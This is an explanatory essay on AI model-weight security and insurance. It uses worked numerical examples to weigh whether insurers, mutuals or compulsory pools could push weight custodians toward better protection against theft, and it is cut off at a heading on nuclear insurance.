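# Insurers as private security regulators of AI model custody

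## Model weights, their custodians, and how insurance works

Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer that has promised to pay for a loss wants to prevent it, so it has a reason to require precautions from its customers, check that they take them, and charge more to those who don't. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, recounts how fire insurers in eighteenth-century Philadelphia encouraged people to build in brick. Trout works for a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk and, like others, he wants insurers to play a similar role for advanced AI. They might help protect the AI model itself, which a thief can copy and use.

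### Weights and copies

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. RAND (2024), the American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The weights are stored in files, which total terabytes for the largest models. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, and computing power to run the model. The thief might work out the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated the computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one) at 2024 prices. Weights are worth stealing because running a copy costs so much less than training the model.

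Unlike the owner of a stolen car, the owner of a stolen file still has the original, may not notice the theft, and cannot get the copy back. A developer that runs a model on machines it controls can monitor how people use it, cut off abusers and update the safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which concerns deliberate public release, notes that the developer can do none of this with a downloaded copy. The same is true of a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves could strip the safeguards from the most capable models and would not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a legitimate developer. A court could order a thief to delete the file but might never learn whether he had made other copies.

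How often model weights have been stolen depends on what counts as theft. RAND found at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. Both statements can be true if a leak by someone authorized to hold the file is not a theft. An insurance policy would need to state whether such a leak counts as theft.

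### Who holds the weights

A custodian is any party that holds weights, or a share or key that helps to reveal them. The developer is the first custodian but often not the only one, because a model can answer requests only on machines loaded with its weights. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of such machines, describes how this work is spread across rented chips and shared data centres. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gets computing power from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*. Its commitment to Amazon alone is at least $110 billion by April 2036, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Such contracts do not determine who could read the weights, because a host may own the building and the chips while encryption keeps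 the file from its staff.

Each custodian adds employees and suppliers who could put the weights at risk. RAND identified 38 ways to attack weights, including bribery, vendors with access to information, and extra copies under weaker protection. It also grades defences on five security levels, by the strength of attacker each should withstand. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk. Anthropic told investors in October 2026 that someone might take a job there under a false identity to reach proprietary data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The same month, US agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*. The charge does not concern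 weights, but the alleged method required no hacking.

### Dividing the weights among several holders

A developer could also use secret sharing so that no single host holds anything usable. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) describes the method. The owner divides a secret into *n* shares so that any *k* of them are enough to recover it, but *k* − 1 reveal nothing about it. In a two-of-three scheme, *n* is 3 and *k* is 2.

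Suppose the secret is the number 5 and all arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 17. The owner picks a random number, say 3, and forms the line *q*(*x*) = 5 + 3*x*, whose value at *x* = 0 is the secret. Host A receives *q*(1) = 8, host B receives *q*(2) = 11 and host C receives *q*(3) = 14. Host A knows one point, but for each of the 17 possible secrets exactly one line runs through that point, so A learns nothing about the secret. Hosts A and B together can subtract 8 from 11 to find the slope, 3, and then subtract 3 from 8 to get the secret, 5.

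The owner can split a file of weights into shares block by block, using a fresh random number for each block. Alternatively, the owner can encrypt the file and split only the short key, which is closer to the use Shamir mainly had in mind, managing keys. Either way, the two-of-three scheme withstands the destruction of one share and the exposure of one share. Ordinary backup copies protect against destruction, but each one increases the risk of exposure.

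If the hosts reassemble the file on one machine to run the model, a thief could steal the whole model from that machine. Cryptographers therefore try to compute on the shares without joining them. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) does this with three parties for BERT, a small, old language model, and hides the weights as long as every party follows the protocol. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) instead gives each host one section of the model and keeps transforming the sections so that pieces taken at different times no longer fit together. Its tests used models with billions of parameters, which is small by current standards.

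*Silent Guardians* (2026) gives the general rule that if a secret-sharing scheme keeps a secret from any *t* servers, then *t* + 1 of them can rebuild it. In the two-of-three case, two hosts that collude can combine their shares and each get a full copy of the model.

A thief can reach the same point without any conspiracy. Suppose, with invented figures, that each of the three hosts has an independent 5% chance of a breach in any year. The chance that thieves breach at least two hosts in a year is then about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single host with the whole file. If all three hosts use the same access software, and there is also a 2% chance each year of a flaw in it that opens all of them at once, the total rises to about 2.7%, most of it from the shared flaw. Shamir noted that the owner can issue new shares at intervals, so that a thief cannot combine an old share with a newer one.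 This helps against separate breaches spread over time, but not against simultaneous ones.

So the safety of the arrangement depends on how separate the hosts really are in ownership, staff and software. An insurer that covers host A can inspect it, but whether a theft succeeds also depends on hosts B and C, which may have different insurers or none.

### A policy from application to claim

Larkfield Hosting, an invented company, stores the weights of one developer's model. It wants an insurance policy that pays up to $100 million (the limit) after Larkfield bears the first $10 million of any loss (the retention).

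Larkfield starts with a broker, an intermediary who acts for the buyer and knows which insurers take which risks. The broker sends insurers Larkfield's application, which describes who can reach the weights, how the company protects them and what has gone wrong before. An underwriter at one insurer decides whether to accept the risk, on what conditions and at what price. In this simplified example, she considers only one event, a theft that would cost Larkfield $60 million, and estimates its chance at 5% a year. The insurer would pay $50 million of that, so its expected cost is $2.5 million a year. She adds $500,000 for expenses, capital and profit, and quotes a premium of $3 million.

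The contract sets conditions that Larkfield must meet, such as requiring a hardware key for every administrator and reporting an incident within three days. It also contains exclusions, which are clauses that remove a kind of loss from cover. An exclusion might apply to theft by Larkfield's own directors, or to attacks that form part of a war.

A single policy may include both first-party and third-party cover. First-party cover pays for Larkfield's own losses, such as investigators' fees and interrupted business. Third-party cover pays what Larkfield owes to others, such as the developer whose model it lost or, conceivably, a stranger harmed by someone using the stolen copy. The developer needs its own first-party cover if it wants to insure what the model is worth to it.

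The insurer may not want to bear the $100 million risk alone. It can buy reinsurance, which is insurance for insurers, so that a reinsurer repays the part of a claim above, say, $20 million. Larkfield never deals with the reinsurer, but the reinsurer may still influence what cover Larkfield can buy, since an insurer will hesitate to sell cover it cannot reinsure.

After the theft, Larkfield makes a claim, and the insurer investigates whether the policy covers the event, whether Larkfield kept to the conditions and whether its application was true. If the claim is valid and the loss is $60 million, Larkfield bears $10 million and the insurer pays $50 million, of which the reinsurer returns $30 million. A loss of $8 million would fall within the retention, so Larkfield would pay all of it. If the loss were $400 million, the insurer would pay only its $100 million limit, and Larkfield would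 owe $290 million on top of its retention. If Larkfield could not pay, it would be what lawyers call judgment-proof, and the people it had harmed would bear the rest. Developers are concerned about losses beyond any plausible limit. Anthropic warned in its filing that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident involving its models, as IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic* reports.

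After paying, the insurer has a right called subrogation, which lets it take Larkfield's place and sue whoever caused the loss. The thief, who still has the weights, is probably out of reach, but the vendor whose faulty software let him in is easier to find. If the vendor is also insured, the two insurers will argue over which of them should cover the $50 million.

### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make a theft more likely, because policyholders have less reason to take care once someone else bears the loss. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that this effect, called moral hazard, grows mainly with the amount of cover.

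Suppose Larkfield could buy a security control for $2 million a year that would cut the annual chance of the $60 million theft from 5% to 1%. Without insurance, the control would save Larkfield 4% of $60 million, or $2.4 million a year on average, so it would be worth buying. With insurance at a fixed premium, Larkfield would lose only its $10 million retention in a theft. The control would then save it only $400,000 a year, so Larkfield wouldn't buy it.

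The insurer can fix this through the premium. The control cuts the insurer's expected cost by $2 million a year, so the insurer can offer to lower the premium from $3 million to $1 million if Larkfield installs it. Larkfield then saves $2.4 million in total, so it buys the control. But the insurer must be able to tell whether the control is in place and working, and must know roughly how much it reduces expected losses.

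Even then, Larkfield has only returned to the care it would have taken uninsured. Trout uses the term "net regulatory effect" only when the insurer's efforts more than offset the moral hazard of its cover, so that harm falls overall. He expects this where the policyholder's incentives were poor to begin with. If Larkfield's managers had believed that the chance of theft was 1% when it was really 5%, they would never have bought the control on their own, but a $3 million quotation might change their minds. Harm to outsiders is harder for insurers to reduce. If the theft also did $500 million of damage for which nobody could hold Larkfield liable, neither Larkfield nor the insurer would include that sum in its calculations.

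### What an insurer can do about conduct

Trout's two papers between them describe all the main tools. Applied to Larkfield, they are these:

- Refusal. The insurer can decline the application, which matters most if a customer, a lender or the law insists that Larkfield have cover. Otherwise Larkfield can go without or try elsewhere.
- Conditions. Cover can depend on a particular control, so that Larkfield has no choice between the control and a higher price.
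- Price, as in the discount from $3 million to $1 million.
- Retention. At $30 million instead of $10 million, the control would be worth $1.2 million a year to Larkfield even under a fixed premium. That is still too little to justify buying it.
- Inspection, before the policy starts or while it runs. Trout reports that cyber insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously, where they once relied on annual questionnaires.
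- Advice. An insurer sees what went wrong at many companies and can pass it on, though Larkfield is free to ignore it.
- Disputed claims. The insurer can refuse to pay if Larkfield broke a condition or misdescribed its defences. The prospect may keep Larkfield honest beforehand, but the refusal itself comes after the copy has gone.

Insurers can also pay for safety research or lobby for stricter rules, which act on a whole industry at once.

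An insurer can use any of these tools without making the weights harder to steal. Larkfield might meet a condition only on paper, or treat the higher premium as a cost of business and pass it on to the developer. Trout favours insurers as regulators, but he describes a worse case from cyber insurance. Lawyers supplied by the insurer stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the policyholder, for fear of creating evidence of negligence. This may have reduced the insurer's exposure to lawsuits, but the policyholder lost its chance to learn how the attackers got in. The dispute over insurers as security regulators is about when their tools lead a custodian to take measures that would stop a thief, and when they only determine who pays for the theft.

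## The cases for and against insurers as security regulators

Much of the case for insurers goes back to Ben-Shahar and Logue's *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), which compares insurers with governments as safety regulators. Whoever sets a safety rule needs to know how people behave, what goes wrong and how much a precaution helps. Government inspectors often see only a small sample of the conduct they regulate, and their pay does not depend on results. Judges learn only what the two sides bring to court. An insurer collects records of losses from its policyholders, uses them to set prices and check claims, and loses money when it misreads them.

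Ben-Shahar and Logue also expect competition to help. Suppose an insurer requires a precaution that costs a custodian $1 million a year and cuts expected annual claims by $3 million. The insurer can lower the annual premium by $2.5 million and still keep $500,000. The custodian ends up $1.5 million a year better off than with a rival that requires no precautions, so the stricter insurer wins the customer. This works only if the precaution is worth more than it costs and the insurer knows it. Ben-Shahar and Logue's examples include car, home and workers' compensation insurance, where claims arrive every day. Thieves have rarely, if ever, taken the weights of a leading model, so an insurer would have almost no claims records of its own to learn from.

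Insurers need risk to sell policies, and Avraham and Porat's *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) warns that they might therefore act to preserve long-term risks. Trout replies that once an insurer has sold a policy at a fixed price, it profits from every claim it prevents before the policy expires. Lower risk also means lower premiums and so more customers, and large companies buy insurance partly for the safety advice that comes with it. Both views could be right over different periods, since an insurer wants no theft this year but might lose business if the threat of theft disappeared.

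The favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories. Insurers founded it in 1894 to manage the new hazards of electricity, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The laboratory studied those hazards, wrote standards and certified products, including light bulbs. Insurers could share the cost of the research, and the certificates meant they did not have to test every lamp in every house they covered. But thieves study security tests and look for ways round them, so a certificate for a custodian's defences would go out of date faster than one for a lamp.

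The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the start-up that employs Trout, wants to do for AI what the laboratory did for electricity. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, The Cognitive Revolution's page for an interview about the company, describes a plan to combine insurance with technical standards that the company updates often (its own is called AIUC-1) and periodic audits to check that customers meet them. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist explain that large companies hesitate to buy from a young AI vendor without insurance. The vendor can't get insurance without the safeguards that insurers require, so it must adopt them to make sales. They point to Microsoft, which promised in late 2023 to protect customers of its Copilot tools against copyright claims. Within months, OpenAI, Adobe and others had made similar promises, and smaller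 vendors bought insurance to match them.

Those customers were asking for protection against their own losses, but someone who rents a chatbot has much less reason to demand insurance for strangers whom a thief might harm with a stolen copy. Demand for insurance against the theft of model weights would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps a developer choosing a host, a bank lending to a host, or a legislature.

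AIUC, which Dattani and Kvist founded, would profit if policymakers accepted this case. Trout says that the company did not fund his 2025 paper on regulation by insurance, and that he finished the research for his 2026 article before he joined. The longer 2026 report lists authors from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic, but states that not all of them endorse every claim.

### Insurers and hired auditors

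Several American proposals would give the job to auditors instead. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes schemes in which governments license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, that compete to certify AI developers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire these organizations. Connecticut has created a pilot program with up to five of them. Developers would typically choose and pay their own certifiers, which the institute thinks gives certifiers a reason to be lenient. The institute would rather require developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own capital.

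An auditor might earn $500,000 for certifying the defences of Larkfield, the invented host from the previous section. Being strict may lose it that fee to a more lenient rival. If it passes Larkfield too easily and thieves take the weights, its reputation suffers, but it normally pays no claim. The insurer that accepted Larkfield for a $3 million premium would pay $50 million after the same theft, more than sixteen years of premiums.

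The insurer still has to win Larkfield's business. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that brokers and clients press cyber insurers to keep their assessments light, and that many insurers rely on questionnaires to avoid upsetting customers. The underwriter's interests may also differ from the insurer's. Trout cites a suggestion that underwriters underprice risks whose claims arrive years later, because they gain from the sale now and leave the losses to their successors. Theft of weights may be one of those risks, since it could go unnoticed for a long time. An insurer could help by hiring the auditor itself, which would change who bears the financial cost of a lenient audit.

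### The net regulatory effect

The usual objection to insurers as regulators is moral hazard, which Trout models in a 2025 paper. He starts with an ideal world in which everyone is rational, well informed and uninsured, and courts make people pay for the harm they cause. A custodian in that world would take the efficient level of care, adding precautions until the next one cost more than the harm it prevented. Real-world distortions can raise care above that level but more often lower it. Insurance lowers care further through moral hazard, while the insurer's own efforts raise it. The result is a net regulatory effect if care ends up better than before the custodian bought insurance, and a net hazard if it ends up worse.

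Suppose efficient care requires a custodian to use hardware keys for administrators and constantly monitor data leaving the building. Before buying insurance, the custodian uses the keys but doesn't monitor the data. Once it has cover at a fixed price, it stops using the keys too. If the insurer makes the custodian use the keys again, it only undoes the harm caused by its own policy. The weights are safer than they were before the insurance only if the insurer also gets the custodian to install the monitoring.

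Sceptics think insurers rarely go beyond basic precautions. Trout counts among them the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who in 2022 coined the term "regulation thesis" for the claim that insurers act as regulators. According to Trout, both sides accept that insurance sometimes reduces harm overall, but they disagree about how often, how much and under what conditions.

In Trout's model, whether insurers improve care depends first on how bad the custodian's incentives were without insurance, because an insurer can't improve on efficient care. He finds several problems with AI developers' incentives. They are racing for a market in which the winner may take most of the business. A developer that pays for safety research shares the benefit with its competitors. One disaster could turn the public against the whole industry, as Three Mile Island did with nuclear power, but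 each company would rather leave the cost of avoiding it to the others. Start-up founders also tend to be optimistic, and the company most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger.

Trout expects insurers to add little where a firm harms its own customers, since customers can buy from someone else. He expects them to add most where the harm is rare, large and falls on outsiders. A theft of model weights fits that description, but it is also a crime, and Trout acknowledges that crime is harder for insurers to deal with because criminals change their methods and better security at one firm can send them to another. He doesn't estimate the size of the net effect, and he says the model needs more empirical testing. The model identifies when insurers could help, but it can't show that they would improve security at any actual custodian.

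### Which losses reach the premium

How much an insurer can improve a custodian's security depends on how much of the harm from a theft the insurer would have to pay for. In a hypothetical example, a custodian faces a 2% annual chance of theft, and a control costing $5 million a year would cut that chance to 1%. If a theft would cost the custodian $200 million, the control would save it 1% of that, or $2 million a year on average. That is less than the control costs, so the custodian does without it.

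Suppose the theft would also do $800 million of damage to outsiders. The control now prevents an average of $10 million of harm a year, twice its cost, but the custodian will count the additional $8 million only if it would have to compensate the outsiders. Insurance doesn't change this. An insurer that would pay only the custodian's own $200 million loss has no reason to offer a discount of more than $2 million, which is still too little to justify the control. A premium can reflect only losses that law or contract places on the policyholder. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. In comments published by the Institute for Law & AI in 2025, the commenters replied that "insurance likely will not work without liability." The comments give their own opinions, not the institute's.

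Liability alone might be enough. A custodian that knew the odds and could pay the full $1 billion would buy the control anyway. An insurer makes a difference if the custodian misjudges the odds or could not pay. If the custodian has only $300 million to lose, bankruptcy caps its loss at that amount, so the control is worth only $3 million a year to it. An insurer covering the full $1 billion would gain $10 million a year from the control and could offer most of that as a discount.

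| Custodian's position | Most it or its insurer would pay after a theft | Average yearly saving from the control | Is the $5 million control worth buying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears only its own loss | $200 million | $2 million | No |
| Also liable to outsiders, and able to pay | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Also liable to outsiders, but with $300 million to lose | $300 million | $3 million | No |
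| The same custodian, fully insured, with a discount for the control | $1 billion | $10 million | Yes |

The custodian in the last row would not choose full cover voluntarily. Full cover would cost it at least $20 million a year without the control, or $10 million plus $5 million for the control. Going uninsured costs it an average of only $6 million, because its creditors and victims bear the rest. Trout therefore thinks insurance would have to be compulsory to correct the problem. In 2025 he judged that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, and that smaller developers might not. By his figures, Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $2 billion. It is now many times that, so the worry today applies more to minor developers and to hosts like Larkfield.

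California's main AI safety law, S.B. 53, would put very little of the $800 million on a custodian. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, it limits penalties to $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The control in the example would reduce the expected penalty by $10,000 a year. Negligence law might make the custodian liable for more, but a criminal would do the harm, and a court could hold the criminal solely responsible. A developer can require its host by contract to pay for a stolen model, which gives the host and its insurer a reason to protect it, but the strangers a thief might harm have no such contract.

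Even with strict laws and compulsory insurance, a company has no financial reason to limit damage beyond the combined value of its assets and insurance, as an essay in Noema points out. The essay proposes filling this gap with punitive damages, which would increase what companies pay for smaller harms.

### Rivals and neighbours

Abraham and Schwarcz also object, as Trout recounts, that competition can discourage the investments insurers are supposed to make. Suppose an insurer spends $3 million on engineers who repair a custodian's defences, which cuts expected claims by $2 million a year. The insurer recovers its money if the custodian stays for two years. But when the policy comes up for renewal, a rival that has spent nothing can offer the now safer custodian a lower price, or the custodian may decide it no longer needs insurance. An insurer that expects either outcome won't pay for the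 engineers.

Trout accepts the argument but replies that it is weaker when there are few insurers. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on some of the cover that US nuclear plants must buy, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adjusts premiums based on what it finds. Studies of other markets also find that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses. Even with many insurers, the argument applies less to setting security conditions than to employing engineers, because the customer pays for the hardware keys that an insurer demands.

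A large insurer can also take account of benefits that a single customer would ignore. In Trout's example, a fireproof house also protects the houses next door. Its owner has no reason to consider that benefit when he decides how to build, but an insurer that covers the whole street does. The same reasoning applies to hosts that each hold one share of a divided model. Suppose that each host in the two-of-three scheme from the previous section has an independent 5% chance of a breach in a year, and that a theft would cost the three hosts $1 billion, split equally. A control at host A costs $2 million a year and cuts A's chance of a breach from 5% to 1%. The chance that thieves breach at least two hosts then falls by about 0.38 percentage points, which reduces the hosts' expected losses by about $3.8 million a year. A's third of that saving is less than $1.3 million, so neither A nor an insurer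 that covers only A would pay for the control. An insurer of all three hosts would pay for it, but that insurer would also hold a description of all three hosts' defences, which would be useful to a thief.

The calculation changes if several hosts each hold a complete copy of the weights, because a thief then needs to breach only the least secure host. If one insurer improves its customer's security, the thief may go to another host, and the insurer avoids a claim although the weights are no safer. Trout reports that cyber insurers have so far struggled with this kind of coordination problem.

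### Prices that ignore precautions

Insurers can reward only the precautions they can observe. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that cyber insurers mostly can't observe them. For example, insurers use questionnaires to ask whether a company uses encryption, but often miss how the company has set it up, which may determine whether it works. Most premiums therefore depend on the company's revenue and industry. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the American think tank CSIS, makes a similar complaint about AI, noting that cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature and never developed the means of verification that would have let underwriters reduce risk as well as price it. In the example, a fully insured custodian whose premium was based on revenue would save nothing by buying the $5 million control.

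Trout's 2026 article answers an earlier statement of this argument, Schwarcz and Wolff's *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (2025). He first replies that insurers can set conditions of cover without pricing the risk precisely. An insurer can refuse companies that lack multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) without knowing whether it is worth $1 million or $3 million. Cyber insurers have agreed on requiring it, along with software that monitors individual machines for intruders.

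An insurer that makes coverage conditional on security controls still needs to know which controls work. Schwarcz and Wolff say insurers often lack good evidence about this, even in their own claims files, because the lawyers they supply after an incident sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place. Insurers have shown they can agree on a common list of controls, but whether the list has made companies safer has to be judged from the record of cyber insurance.

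Trout's other reply is that crude prices can limit how much of a risky activity a company undertakes, even if they don't make it more careful. Suppose insurers charge $20 million a year for every site that holds a complete copy of the weights, whatever its defences. A custodian that would earn $15 million a year from opening a second site won't open it. It still won't buy the $5 million control for the first site, but there will be one copy to steal instead of two. If the law made it liable for the full loss, a rational custodian that could pay its debts would have made the same decision without insurance, but an overconfident one might have opened the second site.

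This reply holds only if the insurer bases its price on the right thing. A price per site would discourage extra copies. If the price were based on revenue, which Schwarcz and Wolff say is common in cyber insurance, a developer with one well-guarded site would pay the same as a developer with ten poorly guarded ones and equal revenue. This might slow the growth of both companies without giving either a reason to keep fewer copies.

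### Reducing liability instead of harm

A liability insurer can save money by preventing thefts or by making it harder for victims to win in court. Trout considers the second the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail, and Schwarcz and Wolff expect it to happen with AI. They foresee lawyers keeping investigators' findings secret, as in cyber insurance, and symbolic safeguards that look good to a court but don't make the system safer.

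An insurer can have a financial incentive to pay for legal defense instead of security. Suppose it covers only the custodian's liability for the $800 million of outsiders' losses, and a court has a 50% chance of finding the custodian negligent after a theft. With a 2% chance of theft, the insurer's expected cost is $8 million a year. For $1 million, lawyers can reduce the chance of losing in court to 25%, which saves the insurer $4 million. The $5 million security control would also save it $4 million, by halving the chance of theft. So the insurer pays for the lawyers, and the weights are no more secure than before.

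Under strict liability, where the custodian must pay even if it was careful, the lawyers in this example would save nothing. The control would save $8 million, so the insurer would want it. Trout favours strict liability for this reason. He points to American workers' compensation laws, which made employers clearly liable for injuries in the 1910s. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945. Factories also changed in many other ways during those years, so it's hard to tell how much of the fall the insurers caused.

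Strict liability matters even more if, as Trout recommends, one insurer dominates the market. Courts often decide whether a company was negligent by comparing its conduct with common practice in its industry. An insurer that covers the whole industry therefore has a reason to keep common practice undemanding, because a better precaution would make every customer without it look careless. Trout concedes that under a negligence rule such an insurer would bring the worst companies up to the usual standard but might not want to raise that standard. He also notes that courts can hold insurers liable when they take on serious safety work for a customer, which may discourage insurers from doing such work.

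### Catastrophes and companies that insure themselves

Insurers also decline to cover some of the worst outcomes. Trout thinks it "all but guaranteed" that existing policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that insurers are wary of large cyber losses because so many organisations depend on the same few software and cloud companies that a single attack could bring claims from every industry at once. An insurer with no stake in an outcome has no reason to spend money preventing it. If the $800 million in the example came from a power grid attack that used a stolen model, an exclusion might remove it from the premium.

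Trout replies that insurers put the most effort into catastrophic risks when they cover them. Insurers can adjust their prices as claims for small, frequent losses arrive, but one catastrophe could ruin them before they adjust. People in the industry told him that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get far more attention than others. In the studies he cites on pollution insurance, cover for frequent, minor pollution had a weak effect or made matters worse, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks reduced harm. This is probably the best evidence for his view of large risks, although engineers who inspect tanks know how they leak and don't face an adversary.

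So Trout expects insurers to do the most good by covering the risks they are least willing to take. But the report he led for AIUC recommends that ordinary insurers exclude losses they can't yet bear, such as claims from many customers at once after a failure at one AI developer. It leaves society-wide disasters to new institutions, possibly including a mutual insurer owned by the developers.

The richest companies may not need outside insurers. Google and Microsoft already own captives, which are insurers that cover their parent companies, and Trout expects the largest AI firms to use them if the law lets them. A captive has a stronger conflict of interest than an auditor hired by the developer, because the developer owns it. It would share its parent's optimism about the chance of a theft and could hardly refuse cover. Trout would therefore bar companies from using captives to meet an insurance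 requirement.

A company that insures itself avoids moral hazard because it bears its own losses. If it is liable for the full $1 billion and judges the odds correctly, it will buy the $5 million control. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply much of the computing power that advanced models run on, so some of the most important custodians are among the least likely to let an outside insurer tell them how to protect the weights. Smaller hosts, including those that might each hold one share of a divided model, are more likely to need an insurer and to have to meet its requirements.

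### Insurers compared with regulators

Some of the disagreement comes from different comparisons. Ben-Shahar and Logue ask whether insurers can do better than the government. Trout mainly asks whether a company with insurance takes more care than the same company with only the courts to fear. An insurer could pass one test and fail the other. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that insurers can't assess AI companies. Trout answers that a government agency would struggle too, because most people who understand the technology work for those companies. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that regulators face many of the same problems.

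Another worry is that a government relying on insurers will never develop its own expertise. Trout takes this seriously but thinks that private and public rules can support each other. American car insurers, for example, lobbied the government to make airbags compulsory.

Regulators can also order companies to disclose incidents, including companies that have no insurer. Both sides want more mandatory disclosure. Trout supports it because companies that must disclose incidents have less to gain from hiding them. Schwarcz and Wolff support it because insurers and governments both need the data. They argue that American regulators put off mandatory reporting of cybersecurity incidents for as much as twenty years because they wrongly assumed that insurers and other private companies would collect the data themselves.

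## The case for compulsory cover through a mutual or pool

AI developers and insurers probably won't create a market for catastrophe insurance on their own. A developer that buys an expensive policy while its competitors go without puts itself at a disadvantage, and the law may never make it pay for the harm anyway. Trout points out that insurers dislike risks with no claims history and almost no case law. He expects them to refuse, to exclude so much that the policy covers little, or to charge more than 10% of the limit each year. Ordinary cyber policies usually cost between 0.05% and 0.5%. He concludes that the law would have to create the market by requiring developers to insure and making sure that someone will insure them.

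### Two ways to write the law

Trout contrasts a mandate that he expects to achieve almost nothing with one that he would support.

| | Broad, shallow and permissive | Narrow, deep and restrictive |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers, and companies that use their models | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide variety, many of them small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
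| Limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for critical infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for systemic failures of AI agents |
| Who may sell the cover | Any insurer, including a developer's own captive | Insurers with strong financial ratings, and no captives |

The broad mandate would apply to more companies, but probably with little scrutiny of each. Trout expects several insurers that specialise in unusual risks to compete for the business. They would charge little at first to win customers and collect claims data, then learn from losses what works. With so many small policies, few would be worth inspecting closely. The largest developers would insure themselves through captives. One industry insider told Trout that even if the law stopped insurers from excluding catastrophes,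 they would at best set up a working group and at worst give the task to someone who was already busy.

The narrow mandate puts the risk in a few very large policies. An insurer that could lose $2 billion on its first claim can't wait for claims data, so it would have to work out in advance how such a loss might happen. Trout would also require insurers to have a rating of A or better from AM Best, which grades insurers' finances. Without that rule, a developer could buy from a weak insurer that charged little because it could never pay. He would also bar developers from insuring themselves through captives, partly because smaller developers might find no insurer at all if the largest developers did so.

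But requiring this much cover could leave developers with no insurer to buy from. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer a limit of a few hundred million dollars, for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects the ordinary market to fail for limits much above $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion limit would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year. Trout thinks the leading developers could afford high premiums, and he does not want a shortage of insurance to halt AI development.

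The duty to insure would fall on developers, not their hosts, so Larkfield, the invented host from earlier sections, would not have to buy a policy. The developer's insurer could influence Larkfield only by requiring the developer to include security conditions in its hosting contract.

### A mutual, or a pool of insurers

Trout suggests that the cover could be sold by a mutual owned by the developers or by a joint underwriting association, in which many insurers share a risk that none of them would take alone. Insurance regulators have to approve such an association, and the law can force insurers to join. Trout would encourage developers to form a mutual and threaten them with an association if they didn't. Developers would have some reason to prefer the mutual, because it returns its surplus to its members and he therefore expects its premiums to be much lower.

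Trout also expects a mutual to prevent more harm. Its members understand the technology better than an outside insurer could, so they can judge each other's risks and notice a false claim. Because each member pays for the others' mistakes, each has a reason to object to them. Developers could also lend the mutual their engineers. He says nearly all the most prominent cases of insurers succeeding as regulators involve mutuals. That is encouraging, but we can't tell from a list of successes how many mutuals made no difference.

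A mutual or pool would almost certainly be the only seller of this cover. Like the insurer of all three hosts in the previous section, it could profit from prevention that separate insurers wouldn't pay for, including research. If a better way to detect the copying of weights cost $12 million to develop and cut expected claims at each of four developers by $5 million, a shared insurer would save $20 million in claims. And because cover is compulsory, it needn't worry that a safer developer will cancel its policy.

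How the members pay matters as much as who owns the insurer. Trout thinks the worst arrangement is a national compensation fund such as the Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund, which gets most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel of oil. A careless company pays the same tax per barrel as a careful one. His earlier proposal had a similar weakness. Trout (2024) wanted developers to pay a compulsory fee to a government programme for each training run, and recommended basing it on effective compute, roughly the amount of computing behind the model. If the fee were based only on effective compute, a developer would pay the same whether it then guarded the weights well or badly.

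Another proposal, in AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, would have regulators require developers to issue catastrophe bonds as a condition of their licence. Investors in these bonds receive regular payments but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. They would have a reason to estimate the risk, but an investor who held a small part of a bond would have little reason to send an engineer to inspect a data centre.

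### How American nuclear insurance developed

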